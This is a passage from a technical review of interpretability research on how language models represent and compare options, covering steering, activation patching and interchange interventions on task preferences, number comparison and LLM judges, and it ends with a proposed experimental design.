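Activation patching suggests a reason for the difference. Gilg and colleagues ran each pair in both orders and copied the hidden state at the end of the user's message from one run into the other. Copying it at a single layer reversed the choice in more than half the cases for layers 28 to 34, but almost never for layers up to 24 or from 35 on. By around layer 28, information that decides the choice has reached the end of the message, so an edit to the tasks' own tokens comes too late to change the choice. From layer 35 on, the model has already used the information, although a probe can still read it.

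In a smaller set of pairs, copying the state into a prompt with the same two tasks made the model reverse its choice 84% of the time. When the researchers replaced both tasks with unrelated ones, the choice still reversed 31% of the time, so part of the copied state seems to be a position, such as "the second task". The rest had an effect only when the preferred task was one of the options. The copied state is therefore closer to a completed choice than to a value, while the edits at layer 23 act on something earlier.

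### What the direction might represent

The steering result could mean that the model encodes a value for each task, or that the steered direction makes the model follow its prompt more closely. The experiments are strong evidence against the second explanation. Under the cruel persona, closer compliance would always favour the harmful task, but Gemma picked whichever task the edit had raised, including harmless ones. Across the six personas, steering both tasks moved the share from about 5% to 95% on average. The effect persisted when the persona's description was in an earlier message. The direction also came from a probe trained on prompts without any persona.

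Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that these controls don't rule out every explanation based on instructions or on how salient a task is. Adding the direction to a task's tokens might only mark that task as the one to pick. This is less likely because the direction comes from prompts that offered no choice. But those prompts did ask for a reply, so the direction could encode how readily the model makes a piece of text the subject of what it writes next.

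In every steering trial, the model chose which task to complete, so a higher value and a "pick this one" mark would both make a task more likely to be chosen. Asking which task to leave out would distinguish them, because a higher value should make the model less likely to name the task, whereas a mark should make it more likely. Asking which of the two descriptions is longer would also help, since only a mark should affect the answer. Gilg and colleagues report neither test.

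Experiments on a smaller model show that steering an option along a positive-sounding direction can fail to make the model pick it. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) built two directions in Qwen3-8B from conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule and receives feedback of +1 or −1. The first contrasts text after the point where a paragraph satisfies the rule with text before it, and tracks confidence that the current attempt is going well. The second contrasts a paragraph written after the first positive feedback with one written before it.

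Steering one word in a list of options along the second direction raised the rate at which the model chose that word from 37.7% to 44.1%. Steering along the first direction did not raise it. Jiang and colleagues interpret the second direction as a general sense of how good something is. But their prompt asked for the item that "stands out to you the most", so a direction for salience would also have raised the rate.

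Another possibility is general valence, a broad scale from bad to good that is not specific to tasks. Lu and colleagues argue that a single such axis underlies many judgments. They asked Qwen2.5-14B whether it supported statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and took the direction along which its hidden states varied most. Positions on this axis correlated at 0.89 with the model's answers. Steering along it made the model judge news headlines as more positive or more negative. The axis also aligned almost perfectly with the difference between true and false statements about alphabetical order.

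In one experiment, the model had to choose between two words without further context. Steering favoured the positive word in pairs such as "correct" and "incorrect" but had no average effect on neutral pairs such as "apple" and "banana". The average could hide effects on individual neutral pairs. Neither word is the positive one, so steering could have favoured the first-named word in some pairs and the second in others, and these effects would cancel out.

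Gilg and colleagues' probe also separates true statements from false ones, which would be expected if it had found much the same axis. The value-first account could still hold in that case. If Gemma placed each task on a general scale of good and bad and chose the higher one, a task's position on that scale would be its item value for this choice. But the scale might only reflect how pleasant or acceptable a text is, and a strong edit to it might override whatever Gemma normally compares. To distinguish these possibilities, it would help to test tasks where the pleasantness or acceptability of the text differs from the model's preference, such as a tragic story that it likes to write and a cheerful form that it dislikes filling in.

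### Choosing without the direction

If Gemma normally relies on this direction, removing it should change its choices. Gilg and colleagues removed the component along this direction from the hidden states at every token, including at layer 23, and compared Gemma's most frequent answer to each pair with its usual one. The answers matched in 98% to 99% of pairs. When the researchers removed random directions instead, the answers matched in 75% to 96% of pairs.

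They suggest that Gemma's choice draws on many directions, so it can do without this one. Their new probes make this plausible, because they still predicted utilities after the main direction was removed. The measure is also coarse. If the direction supplied half of every choice margin, removing it would cut log-odds of 4 to 2, which would show in the margins but never change the most frequent answer.

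It is still unclear why removing a random direction changed more answers than removing the direction that steers best, even though a random direction usually holds only a tiny part of a hidden state. Gemma's choices change when researchers steer with this best direction, but we don't yet know how much they depend on it without steering.

### Pain, pleasure and risk

Two other studies found signals that a probe could read easily but that had little or no influence on choices. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (Bianco and Shiller, 2026) gave Gemma-2-9B a game in which the model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points. Some prompts added that picking 3 would cause it pain, and others that picking 2 would give it pleasure. Gemma almost never picked 3 when told it would cause pain, and often gave up a point to pick 2 when told it would give pleasure.

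Probes told the pain and pleasure prompts apart perfectly from the first layers onward. A probe that only counted words scored 0.74, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But the words "pain" and "pleasure" are enough to tell the prompts apart, and a well-fitted word count should find them, so the gap is weak evidence of anything deeper than wording.

Bianco and Shiller then steered the last token's state at layer 15 along the line from the average pain state to the average pleasure state. Without steering, the log-odds of 2 over 3 were 1.25. The strongest steering moved them to 2.19 in one direction and −0.31 in the other, while weak steering barely changed them. At layer 13, the effect was reversed. Replacing the whole state at layer 15 with the average pain or pleasure state left the log-odds at 1.25, and removing the state's component along the pain-pleasure line lowered them to 1.125.

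The design gives little reason to expect more, because both kinds of prompt favour 2 over 3, one by making 3 painful and the other by making 2 pleasant. Shifting the signal from pain towards pleasure therefore adds a reason to pick 2 but removes a reason to avoid 3, and these effects oppose each other. The experiment shows that large shifts in the signal can influence the choice, but it doesn't test whether the model gives each option a value.

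Walsh and Barkett (2026) report a clearer failure in *Representation Without Control*. They studied the realization effect, the finding that people take more risks after an open loss, such as a fall in the price of shares they still hold, and fewer after a settled one. In Gemma 3 4B, they computed a direction by taking the difference between the model's average internal states at layer 18 for settled and open outcomes. The settled version of a scenario scored higher along this direction than the open version in 91% of new pairs, and in 81% of the pairs that asked for a bet.

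Steering along this direction did not control the bets. The model had to choose a wager from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level from 1 to 5. Edits towards "settled" raised the average wager by 7 to 15 francs, but an edit towards "open" also raised it by 12 francs. The median change was zero in every case. Walsh and Barkett think the direction tracks whether an outcome is settled but does not influence how the model sets the numbers.

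A null result of this kind is informative only if the unsteered model uses the distinction between settled and open outcomes. Walsh and Barkett gave the prompts to 25 models without steering and did not reproduce the human pattern, in which larger settled losses go with lower wagers. Larger settled losses went with higher wagers instead. When asked directly whether an outcome was settled or open, Gemma 3 4B was right only 52% of the time, although a duplicated instruction in some of these prompts may have confused it. The model may therefore not use the distinction when it bets.

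### What could account for the difference

| Study and model | What the direction separates | Place of the edit | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilg and colleagues, Gemma-3-27B | tasks the model tends to choose or reject | tokens of each task | share choosing the task goes from 1% to 99% |
| Jiang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | text after and before positive feedback | tokens of one option | 38% to 44% |
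| Lu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B | statements the model supports or opposes | whole prompt | positive words favoured over negative |
| Bianco and Shiller, Gemma-2-9B | pleasure and pain prompts | last token | log-odds from 1.25 to 2.19 or −0.31 |
| Walsh and Barkett, Gemma 3 4B | settled and open outcomes | last token | median change of zero |

Gilg and colleagues fitted their direction to the model's own choices, so it had to capture something that correlates with choosing. The directions for pain and for settled losses instead separate two kinds of prompt, whether or not the model acts on the difference. In Gilg and colleagues' terms, whether a loss is settled is a descriptive fact, so a failure to steer with the settled-loss direction gives little evidence about evaluative representations.

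Where the edit is made matters at least as much. Editing the tokens of one task can raise the model's preference for that task over the other. The last token is shared by both options, so an edit there can favour one only if the direction itself points to that option. The form of the answer may also matter, because an edit that changes a choice between two tasks may be too weak to change a number that the model gives by default.

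Steering along a direction fitted to choices doesn't always change them, however. Gilg and colleagues repeated their experiment on Qwen-3.5-122B, where the probe had predicted utilities even better than in Gemma. Steering shifted choices by between −5 and 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma, and much stronger edits didn't help. They point out that Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward blocks, and that steering along a single direction is known to work less well in such models.

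But this was a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, and it tested only six layers. One was a quarter of the way through the network, and the other five were at the halfway point or later. In Gemma, steering worked between 27% and 42% of the way through, and the Qwen pilot tested no layers in that range.

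## Tracing the comparison through the network

When editing a hidden state changes a model's answer, we learn that the state matters, but not what the later layers do with it. To find out, some researchers have traced comparisons through the network one component at a time. They have made the most progress with numbers written in the prompt, which the model doesn't have to recall.

### An early circuit for comparing years

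Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model. They gave it unfinished sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next number should be above 32. On average, the model assigned sensible numbers a total probability 82 percentage points higher than the others.

The attention in each layer consists of several heads that work independently. In GPT-2, a few heads in the middle layers bring the 32 to the final token, where the feed-forward blocks of the last four layers raise the scores of larger numbers. To test this circuit, the researchers let the true starting year affect the output only through these components. The rest of the network received a sentence whose starting year ended in 01, and the model kept 89.5% of its performance.

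These sentences contain only one number to compare. The circuit turns 32 into a preference for certain next tokens and doesn't need a value for a second item. Hanna and colleagues also found that GPT-2 arranges numbers in an orderly way, but they wrote that their experiments "struggle to prove" causally that it uses this arrangement. *Beyond Components* (2025) later examined three of the heads more closely. One head locates the year mainly through a single component and another through several, but these findings describe where the heads attend and don't explain how the network encodes the year.

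### Swapping one variable between two runs

Hindupur and colleagues supplied the missing evidence for another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They gave it one worked example, then asked it for the larger of two numbers. They mainly used interchange interventions, a form of activation patching that tests a specific hypothesis about the algorithm the model uses.

Suppose the hypothesis is that the model encodes the first number along a direction $v$ of length 1. The researchers run the model on 60 and 10, and again on 3 and 10. In the second run, they change only the state's position along $v$:

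$$h' = h + v\,v^{\top}(h_{60} - h),$$

where $h$ is the state in the run with 3 and $h_{60}$ is the state at the same place in the run with 60. If the hypothesis is right, the model should now make the comparison as if the first number were 60. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the model gives the answer that the hypothesis predicts. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) notes that a perfect score for every variable means that all possible swaps have the same effect in the network as in the hypothesised algorithm.

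Hindupur and colleagues often used distributed alignment search to find $v$. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced this method, which starts with an arbitrary direction and adjusts it step by step so that the swaps produce the predicted answer more often. Partial least squares, by contrast, never tests a direction's effect on the answer. Distributed alignment search can also look for several directions at once. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes it as activation patching in a transformed set of coordinates.

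The search optimises for control over the answer, so its success on the training examples means little. Hindupur and colleagues found a direction that scored 100% on 16 training examples but 69% on new ones, so they trained on 128 examples and tested on 400 others.

A successful search can also suggest the wrong variable. The 2023 paper found what looked like a perfect representation of whether one word entails another, but it consisted of representations of the individual words. The same method also found a representation of whether two items were equal, which did not break down into representations of the items.

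### From 60 and 10 to a verdict

In the prompt "The maximum of 60 and 10 is", the state at the last digit of 60 is the first that can represent the whole number, because Qwen splits numbers into digits. By layer 13, this state encodes 60 by its position along one direction, $u$. The position increases roughly with the logarithm of the number. This encoding can't depend on the 10, which the model hasn't processed yet. The state at the last digit of 10 encodes that number along another direction, $v_2$.

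In layer 14, an attention head copies the code for 60 to the last digit of 10. This head attends to the first number whatever that number is. The copy lies along a third direction, $v_1$, and the network adds it to what is already there:

$$x = f_1(60)\,v_1 + f_2(10)\,v_2,$$

where $f_1$ and $f_2$ convert a number into a position along its direction, and the formula leaves out the rest of the state. Since $v_1$ and $v_2$ are nearly perpendicular, the sum doesn't merge the two numbers. It keeps them side by side, like the coordinates of a point on a map. The pair 60 and 10 gives a point on one side of the line where the two numbers are equal, and 10 and 60 gives a point on the other side.

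The model's method is more complicated than a single subtraction, which would be enough to tell which number is larger. Each important neuron in layer 14's feed-forward block responds only to some pairs of numbers. Some neurons detect that the numbers fall within a certain range, and others compare the two numbers, but only within a range. Neurons in layer 15 combine these partial results. Some of them respond positively whenever the second number is larger and negatively whenever it is smaller. They write the result along a single direction, which for 60 and 10 indicates the first number. The model then answers with the number in that position.

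This last step explains why swapping a code can make the model answer with the smaller number. In a trial with 12 and 61, the researchers replaced the code for 12 with the code for 99, and the model answered 12. The code for 99 led to the first number being chosen, but the model took the digits of its answer from the prompt, where the first number was still 12.

Swapping a whole state shows even more clearly that the digits come from a separate source. In a prompt with 71 and 52, the researchers replaced the state at the last digit of 52 with the state from a run on 71 and 89. The model answered 59, combining the untouched 5 of 52 with the 9 of 89. Across all such swaps at the second number, 98% of answers began with the predicted digit, but only 11.5% matched the whole predicted number.

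### The evidence for each step

The table shows interchange intervention accuracy, scored on only the first digit of the answer, when the two runs differed in the first number or in the second. Without a swap, the score would be zero, because the model answered every two-digit pair correctly.

| What the researchers swapped | First number differs | Second number differs |
|---|---|---|
| Code for the first number, $u$, at the first number | 94.0% | – |
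| Whole state at the first number, after layer 13 | 7.2% | – |
| Whole state at the second number, after layer 13 | 0% | 98.0% |
| Copied code, $v_1$, in the output of the attention head | 46.0% | 0% |
| Copied code, $v_1$, in the state after layer 14's attention | 71.0% | – |
| Code for the second number, $v_2$ | 0% | 79.0% |
| Both codes together, as one plane | 81.0% | 94.8% |
| Whole state at the second number, after layer 14 | 82.5% | 98.5% |
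| Verdict direction, after layer 15 | 100% | 65.5% |

The whole-state swaps at the second number show when information about the first number reaches that position. They never carry over a change in the first number after layer 13, but do so in 82.5% of cases after layer 14. Other heads seem to be involved besides the one that copies the number, since swapping $v_1$ in that head's output succeeds less often than swapping $v_1$ after all the heads have contributed.

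The plane spanned by $v_1$ and $v_2$ covers only two of the state's 3,584 dimensions, yet swapping it works almost as well as swapping the whole state. Hindupur and colleagues also set the two coordinates directly to typical positions for chosen numbers, using nine values for each, and the model's answers changed as the map predicts. This is much better evidence than a count of changed answers, which is all El-Shangiti and colleagues reported for birth years.

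To find the neurons that make the comparison, the researchers ranked all 37,888 neurons in the two feed-forward blocks by estimated influence. Twelve neurons, six in each layer, were among the top 20 both when the first number changed and when the second did. Holding these twelve at their original values made swaps in the plane significantly less effective.

The evidence for the verdict direction is less conclusive. The researchers found this direction using pairs of runs that differed in the first number. It worked every time for pairs of that kind, but only about two thirds of the time when the second number differed. Either the model doesn't store the whole verdict along one direction, or the direction they found is slightly wrong.

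### When one direction does more than the whole state

Swapping the whole state at the first number succeeds in only 7.2% of cases in the table, while swapping only its position along $u$ succeeds in 94%. This is hard to explain, because the whole-state swap includes the swap along $u$, so we would expect it to work at least as well. Something else in the state must counteract the change along $u$.

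Mixed answers like 59 can't account for this, because they count as successes in the table if the first digit is right. More troublingly, the search may have found a direction that can change the verdict through a route the model doesn't normally use. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that distributed alignment search can find such shortcuts, and cite the attention head and the neurons as additional evidence.

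Two other results are less open to this objection. First, swapping the whole state at the second number after layer 14 carries over the first number's effect, and that state comes from an ordinary run. Second, swapping $v_2$ works in 79% of cases, although the researchers found this direction without looking at the model's answers. It is the direction along which the states at the second number vary most. The account is therefore weakest on how the model reads the first number's code at its original position.

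The researchers had good reason not to train $v_2$, because distributed alignment search at the second number found a direction that partly encoded which number was larger. This also suggests that some comparison may begin before layer 14, by a route the algorithm leaves out.

### Could the leading digit explain everything?

In every pair used for the swaps, the two numbers had different leading digits and differed by more than 10, so comparing the leading digits would always give the right answer. The model might encode only that 60 starts with 6 and 10 starts with 1, and those codes would still pass every test in the table.

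The shape of the code doesn't settle whether it represents the whole number or only its leading digit. A code for the leading digit would have nine steps, but it would capture about 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the numbers from 10 to 99, so a logarithmic curve would fit it well. The direct changes to the coordinates don't settle it either, because they used only one value per leading digit (15, 25, 35 and so on). Three-digit numbers gave similar codes, but there too the pairs used for the swaps always had different leading digits.

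The model must use the second digit somewhere, because it correctly answered all 8,010 ordered pairs of different two-digit numbers, including the 810 that share a leading digit, such as 62 and 67. A model that compared only leading digits and guessed the rest would get about 95% right. But the correct answers for those 810 pairs might come from different directions, heads or neurons.

The researchers chose numbers with different leading digits because the model writes its answer digit by digit, and for 62 and 67 the first digit is 6 either way. But they also scored many of their swaps on the complete answer, which would work for pairs like 62 and 67 too. If replacing the code for 62 with the code for 69 made the model choose the first number, the code would have to contain more than the leading digit.

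### Three numbers and a running flag

The model extends the same procedure to three numbers. At the second number, it compares the first two and stores a flag for whether the second is larger. At the third, it adds the codes of the first two to the third number's code and stores a flag for whether the third is the largest so far.

| Numbers in the prompt | Flag at the second number | Flag at the third number | Largest |
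|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 10, 45 | no | no | first |
| 10, 60, 45 | yes | no | second |
| 10, 45, 60 | yes | yes | third |

The last number with a "yes" is the largest. If no number has a "yes", the first number is the largest. Hindupur and colleagues suggest that the model may read the flags by checking from the last number backwards. They found an attention head in layer 20 that attends from the final token to the position of the largest number, but they didn't work out how the head finds that position.

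The evidence is weaker than for two numbers. Interchange intervention accuracy was too low to be informative, so the researchers instead measured how far a swap moved the log-odds between two answers. Swapping the second number's code at the third number's position had little effect. They concluded that the model computes separately, at the second number, whether that number is a candidate for the largest.

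Item values save work here, because the model can encode 60 once and copy the code forward whenever another number comes up.

### Separate values without a single subtraction

The value-first account is largely right for this task. The model encodes the first number before it reads the second, and replacing only that encoding, or its copy, can change the model's answer as expected under this account. If the encoding turns out to contain only the leading digit, the model still computes a less precise number for each item.

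The values depend on position. The model encodes the first number along one direction and the second along another, and the values may rise at different rates along the two. The value of 60 doesn't depend on the number it is compared with, but there is no single place in the network where 60 always has the same value. If the two encodings differ slightly, the order of the numbers could affect close comparisons.

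The network compares numbers using neurons that work within separate ranges, not through the single subtraction that Bradley–Terry scores suggest. These neurons can be more sensitive in some ranges than in others, so the choice margin between A and C need not equal the margin between A and B plus the margin between B and C, even though every number has a value. Non-additive choices are therefore compatible with item values, even without noise.

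It is too early to extend this result beyond bare numbers, because Sasaki and colleagues' results for quantities with units favour direct comparison. To compare two rivers, a model would also have to retrieve both lengths, and these experiments do not show that it does so before comparing them.

Hindupur and colleagues studied one model, one prompt and one operation (choosing the maximum). They stress that most of their evidence concerns sufficiency. Changing the codes is enough to change the answer, but the model might still answer correctly without them, because other parts of the network could produce the answer instead.

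### How judges arrive at a rating

No one has traced a comparison between two essays in as much detail, but two studies of LLM judges address closely related questions. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) investigated why a judge's rating can contradict its own yes-or-no answer. For example, Gemma 3 12B gave two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake a similarity rating of 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

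The researchers tested five models on grammar, logical consistency, similarity of meaning, the sentiment of reviews and the helpfulness of replies. The models judged each item in two formats, a rating from 1 to 5 and a verbal label such as "Yes". For each format, the researchers estimated which connections between attention heads and feed-forward blocks carried the difference between a good item and a bad one. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the change in the rating.

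The circuits for the two formats overlapped in the middle and late layers. Feldhus and colleagues call the shared part the latent evaluator and the rest task formatters. When Gemma 3 12B judged grammar, three of the 17 attention heads they analysed belonged to both circuits, nine only to the rating circuit and five only to the other circuit. They conclude that the judge first forms one assessment and then converts it into the requested format, and that this conversion causes the contradictions.

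To test this, they copied the shared part's activity from a prompt that deserved a top rating into a yes-or-no prompt that deserved a "No". If the shared part holds an assessment that both formats use, the answer should change to "Yes" or the equivalent label. The table shows how often the answer changed this way.

| Model | Grammar | Logical consistency | Similarity | Reviews | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
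| Qwen2.5 7B | 100%* | 99% | 100% | 66% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 92%* | 4% | 5% | 31% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25%* | 4% | – | 0% | 22%* |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15% | 4% | 50% | 0% | 8%* |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 1% | 97% | 1% | 5%* |

*26 pairs or fewer.

The smallest Qwen model behaved as predicted, but the answer changed more than half the time in only seven of the 24 combinations. Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures to the formatters, which they think don't always respond to the copied activity. They acknowledge that the shared part's activity might depend on the format.

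Another of their results makes this a serious possibility. A steering direction taken from grammar ratings raised ratings of logical consistency in all five models. In Qwen2.5 7B, for example, the average rose from 2.75 to 4.94. But a direction taken from yes-or-no questions about similarity didn't reliably raise similarity ratings, as it should have if both formats used the same value. The evidence is therefore better for a signal shared across different kinds of rating than for one shared across formats.

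In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang (2026) studied when a rating forms in two 32-layer judges, Themis and Prometheus. They had GPT-4o insert a single error, such as a wrong name or tense, into news summaries. Copying states from the run on the correct summary showed that attention brings information about the error to the final token, mainly around layers 13 to 15 in Themis and over a wider range in Prometheus. Feed-forward blocks in later layers then turn this information into a rating.

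They applied the model's final output step to the state at each earlier layer to see where the rating becomes visible. The rating appeared abruptly at layer 26 in Themis and layer 25 in Prometheus, for all eight kinds of error and on a second set of news summaries. In Themis's base model, it appeared at layer 28. But this method detects the rating only once the state begins to resemble the output tokens "1" to "5". The judge could have encoded an assessment much earlier in a different form, since information about the error reached the final token about ten layers before the rating appeared.

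Neither study tested pairwise verdicts. Vasava and Jiang's judges rated one summary at a time. Feldhus and colleagues took their replies from RewardBench, a collection of preferred and rejected replies, but showed the model only one reply per prompt and asked how helpful it was. In two other tasks, they showed it two sentences at once but asked how the sentences were related, not which was better. These circuits therefore can't explain the conflicts between ratings and verdicts.

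A third format, asking which of two replies is more helpful, would address this. Researchers could check whether the verdict depends on the same components as the ratings. If it did, they could replace the rejected reply's activity in those components with activity from a better reply and see whether the judge then chose the rejected reply.

### Compressing and comparing options

In *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, Eliasof (2026) tested 14 models on 12 sets of multiple-choice questions. For each layer, he measured how strongly the hidden states at different tokens vary together. He then summarised the result as an effective number of dimensions, using the same formula that Chawla and colleagues used to count orderings.

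This number falls to a minimum partway through the network, then rises again. As it rises, the states of the options become related to each other and to the question in ways that depend on the task. Models begin to favour the correct option well after the minimum. In Qwen2.5 7B, the minimum comes about 11% of the way through the network, and accuracy peaks at about 74%. Eliasof calls this pattern "compress-then-compare". It also appears when the prompt asks for a choice between candidate A and candidate B.

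Compression here concerns the whole prompt, and Eliasof didn't look for a value for any option, even though the name sounds like the value-first account. The pattern also isn't specific to choosing. When the prompt asked the model only to inspect the options, the compressed layers were almost exactly the same, and the differences in later layers were too uncertain to count as real. The pattern also appeared while models wrote answers to open questions that had no options.

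In one experiment, Eliasof replaced a single option's hidden states with those of another text of the same length, then measured how likely the model was to write that text as its answer. The new text became the model's first choice in 9.9% of cases (95% confidence interval: 3.3% to 18.1%). Its score relative to the best original option rose by an average of 3.7 in log-probability per token.

When Eliasof put an equally long patch somewhere else in the prompt, the increase was smaller by only about 0.5 to 0.6, so most of it probably has little to do with comparing options. A text's score apparently rises whenever its states are present anywhere in the prompt, perhaps because models tend to repeat what they have read. The difference suggests that the option's own position matters a little, but it could reflect a value for the option, a direct comparison with the others, or a better place to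 copy from.

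## How to design a test that separates the accounts

If a model gives each river its own value, changing one river's value should change every comparison involving that river by an amount we can predict. Hindupur and colleagues came close to testing this for written numbers when they set the codes of both numbers directly. None of the experiments on facts or preferences described so far compared the effects of the same edit when the edited item was paired with different items. Such a test needs suitable items, their choice margins and a direction to edit along.

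### Choosing items and finding a direction

The items' values must not correlate with fame or wording, or editing one will also change the other. For rivers, researchers can pick a set in which the longer ones are no more famous than the shorter ones, much as Lehmann and colleagues did with their balanced subset. For preferences, they can use tasks on a single topic, described in a similar tone. Items near the ends of the scale are a poor choice. When Gilg and colleagues tried to raise the values of harmless tasks in Gemma, there was little effect, perhaps because those values were already high.

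The next step is to record the choice margin for every pair and fit an as-if value $u$ to each item, scaled so that a difference of 1 corresponds to a margin of 1. Researchers should also record the total probability of the two permitted answers, because an edit can break the format of the reply. In Walsh and Barkett's steering runs, only 473 to 483 of the 648 prompts gave usable numbers both with and without steering.

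To find a direction, researchers show the model each item alone and save the hidden state $h$ at the last token of its name. The average change in the state per unit of value is

$$v = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(h, u)}{\mathrm{Var}(u)}, \qquad \text{and} \qquad h_B' = h_B + 1.5\,v$$

raises item B by 1.5. The edit is then about as large as an ordinary difference between items. The direction $v$ is the same as the first component of partial least squares, so it picks up everything that varies with the value, which is why the choice of items matters so much. In Qwen, a number's code also depended on whether the number came first or second. Researchers can allow for this by fitting $v$ separately for each place in the prompt, with a neutral phrase such as "some river" in the other places.

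A trained probe predicts values more accurately than the plain difference between two groups' averages, but it may be worse for steering. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the two uses for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. They built a series of directions, from the plain difference to versions corrected for the variation within each group. They set the steering strengths so that each direction disturbed the model's output on unrelated text by the same amount. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, corrected directions detected the concept best, while directions closer to the plain difference steered best. For truthfulness, the best probe shifted the model's preference between answers only 21% to 64% as much as the plain difference did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the plain difference.

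A probe for river length could have the same problem. If fame adds noise to the reading, the probe may subtract fame to cancel the noise. Steering along the probe's weights would then lower a river's encoded fame as well as increase its encoded length.

The average difference may not steer well either, since edits along the first component made Karl Popper's stated birth year jump back and forth. Researchers should try several directions and layers on spare items, and keep the combination that best shifts the length the model states when asked about one river. For tasks, they can use the model's ratings instead of lengths. They can also check whether the direction depends on the particular items used to find it. When Gilg and colleagues refitted their direction five times, leaving out one collection of tasks each time, the cosine similarity between the new direction and the original ranged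 from 0.705 to 0.959, where 1 means the same direction. Researchers should fix the direction, layer and strength before they edit any comparison.

### The changed-partner test

The main step is to make the same edit to one item each time while changing the item it is compared with. In an invented example, items A, B and C have values 3, 2 and 1, and the model subtracts one value from the other. The margins are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C. If an edit raises B's value by 1.5, to 3.5, the margin of A over B should fall to 3 − 3.5 = −0.5, so the model now picks B. The margin of B over C should rise to 3.5 − 1 = 2.5, and the margin of A over C should stay at 2.

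The last prediction would be trivial if B didn't appear in the prompt. Every prompt should therefore state that a question about length will follow, list all three rivers, and then ask about two of them by position, as in "Which is longer, the first or the third?" Researchers edit B at its position in the list and average the log-odds over all orderings of the list.

The table shows the results that other effects of the edit would produce. In the last column, the question about A and B is reversed, so the values are the log-odds that the model names A as the smaller.

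| What the edit does | A over B | B over C | A over C | A over B, asked for the smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Raises B's item value by 1.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Raises a trait used only to compare A with B | −0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Adds 1.5 for whichever option is listed first | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Adds a "pick this one" mark to B, worth 1.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 2 | −2.5 |
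| Destroys the information about B | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Direct comparison makes no single prediction, so the third row shows only one example of it. In this example, the model compares A with B by basin size and B with C by the number of countries they flow through, and the edit changes only the encoded basin size. Other direct comparers would give different numbers, but B would typically gain more against some partners than against others.

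Averaging the two orders cancels out a bias towards an answer slot, but the bias shows up when the orders are looked at separately. In the first three columns, the margins are 2.5, 2.5 and 3.5 when the first item in the heading is listed first, and −0.5, −0.5 and 0.5 when it is listed second.

A "pick this one" mark gives exactly the same results as an item value until the question is reversed.

Damaging B's state shrinks A's margin over B from 1 to 0, which is the predicted direction. A researcher who compared B only with longer rivers could therefore mistake the damage for a successful edit. Comparing B with C distinguishes the two, because damage lowers B's margin over C and a successful edit would raise it.

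All these figures assume that the model subtracts one value from the other, which is not how Qwen compares written numbers. Researchers can avoid the assumption by finding a real item D with a value of 3.5. The edited B should then have about the same margin as D against every partner. For example, if D beats A by only 0.3, the edited B should also beat A by about 0.3.

A model that compares two rivers directly, by adding up weighted differences between their facts, would still pass this test, because an edit along $v$ raises B by the same amount against every partner. To detect direct comparison, researchers have to trace what the model copies from one river to the other. On the value-first account, the model copies a single number. Researchers could take two rivers of equal value, one with a larger basin and the other flowing through more countries, and swap only the copied basin size.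 The swap should change the margin if the model compares the facts one by one. If the model copies only a total, researchers should find no separate basin size to swap.

### Further predictions and mixed outcomes

If the model gives each item a value, the margin of A over B should shift gradually with the size of an edit to B. If the margin starts at 1, raising B by 0.5, 1 and 1.5 should change it to 0.5, 0 and −0.5, and lowering B by 1.5 should change it to 2.5. An effect that appears only with strong edits, or that shifts the margin in the same direction whether B is raised or lowered, counts against an item value.

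If each item has its own value, a value copied from one pair should also work in another. This test is useful at the second item, where the hidden state may contain the difference between the items instead of the second item's own value. Suppose researchers record the hidden state's position along the direction at D when D follows C, and copy it to B when B follows A. If the copied position encodes D's value, the margin of A over B becomes 3 − 3.5 = −0.5. If it encodes D's lead over C, which is 3.5 − 1 = 2.5, B takes on that lead over A and the margin becomes −2.5.

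Finally, if the model relies on this direction alone, setting A, B and C to their average position along it should bring all three margins to zero. Setting them to the average is safer than setting them to zero, which may be far from any position the model normally uses. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats both as edits of a measurable size, not as neutral ways to remove the signal.

| Outcome | Most likely explanation |
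|---|---|
| B gains as much as D would against every partner, and the effect reverses when the question asks for the smaller item | item values, or a sum of separate comparisons |
| B gains as predicted against distant partners but not against close ones | item values for distant pairs, another method for close ones |
| B gains different amounts against partners of equal value | direct comparison, or values that depend on the partner |
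| An edit to fame changes the verdict and an edit to length does not | surface cues |
| The effect follows the order of listing and averages to zero | bias towards an answer slot |
| B becomes more likely to be named whatever the question | "pick this one" mark |
| The edit changes the stated length but no comparison | comparisons don't use the value encoded there |
| All the edits work as predicted, but removal changes little | the model can use the value but has other routes |

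The second outcome is quite plausible, since the evidence for item values was weakest on close pairs in the studies by Yuchi and colleagues and by Sasaki and colleagues. A model might use a rough length to separate the Nile from the Thames but compare particular facts for the Rhine and the Elbe. One average over all pairs would hide this difference, so researchers should group the partners by distance. They also need to measure log-odds, because the model's answer to a distant pair will rarely change.

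The partner's other traits may matter too. If a model gives age more weight when the partner is old, the same edit could have different effects against two partners of equal value but different ages.

### How interventions mislead

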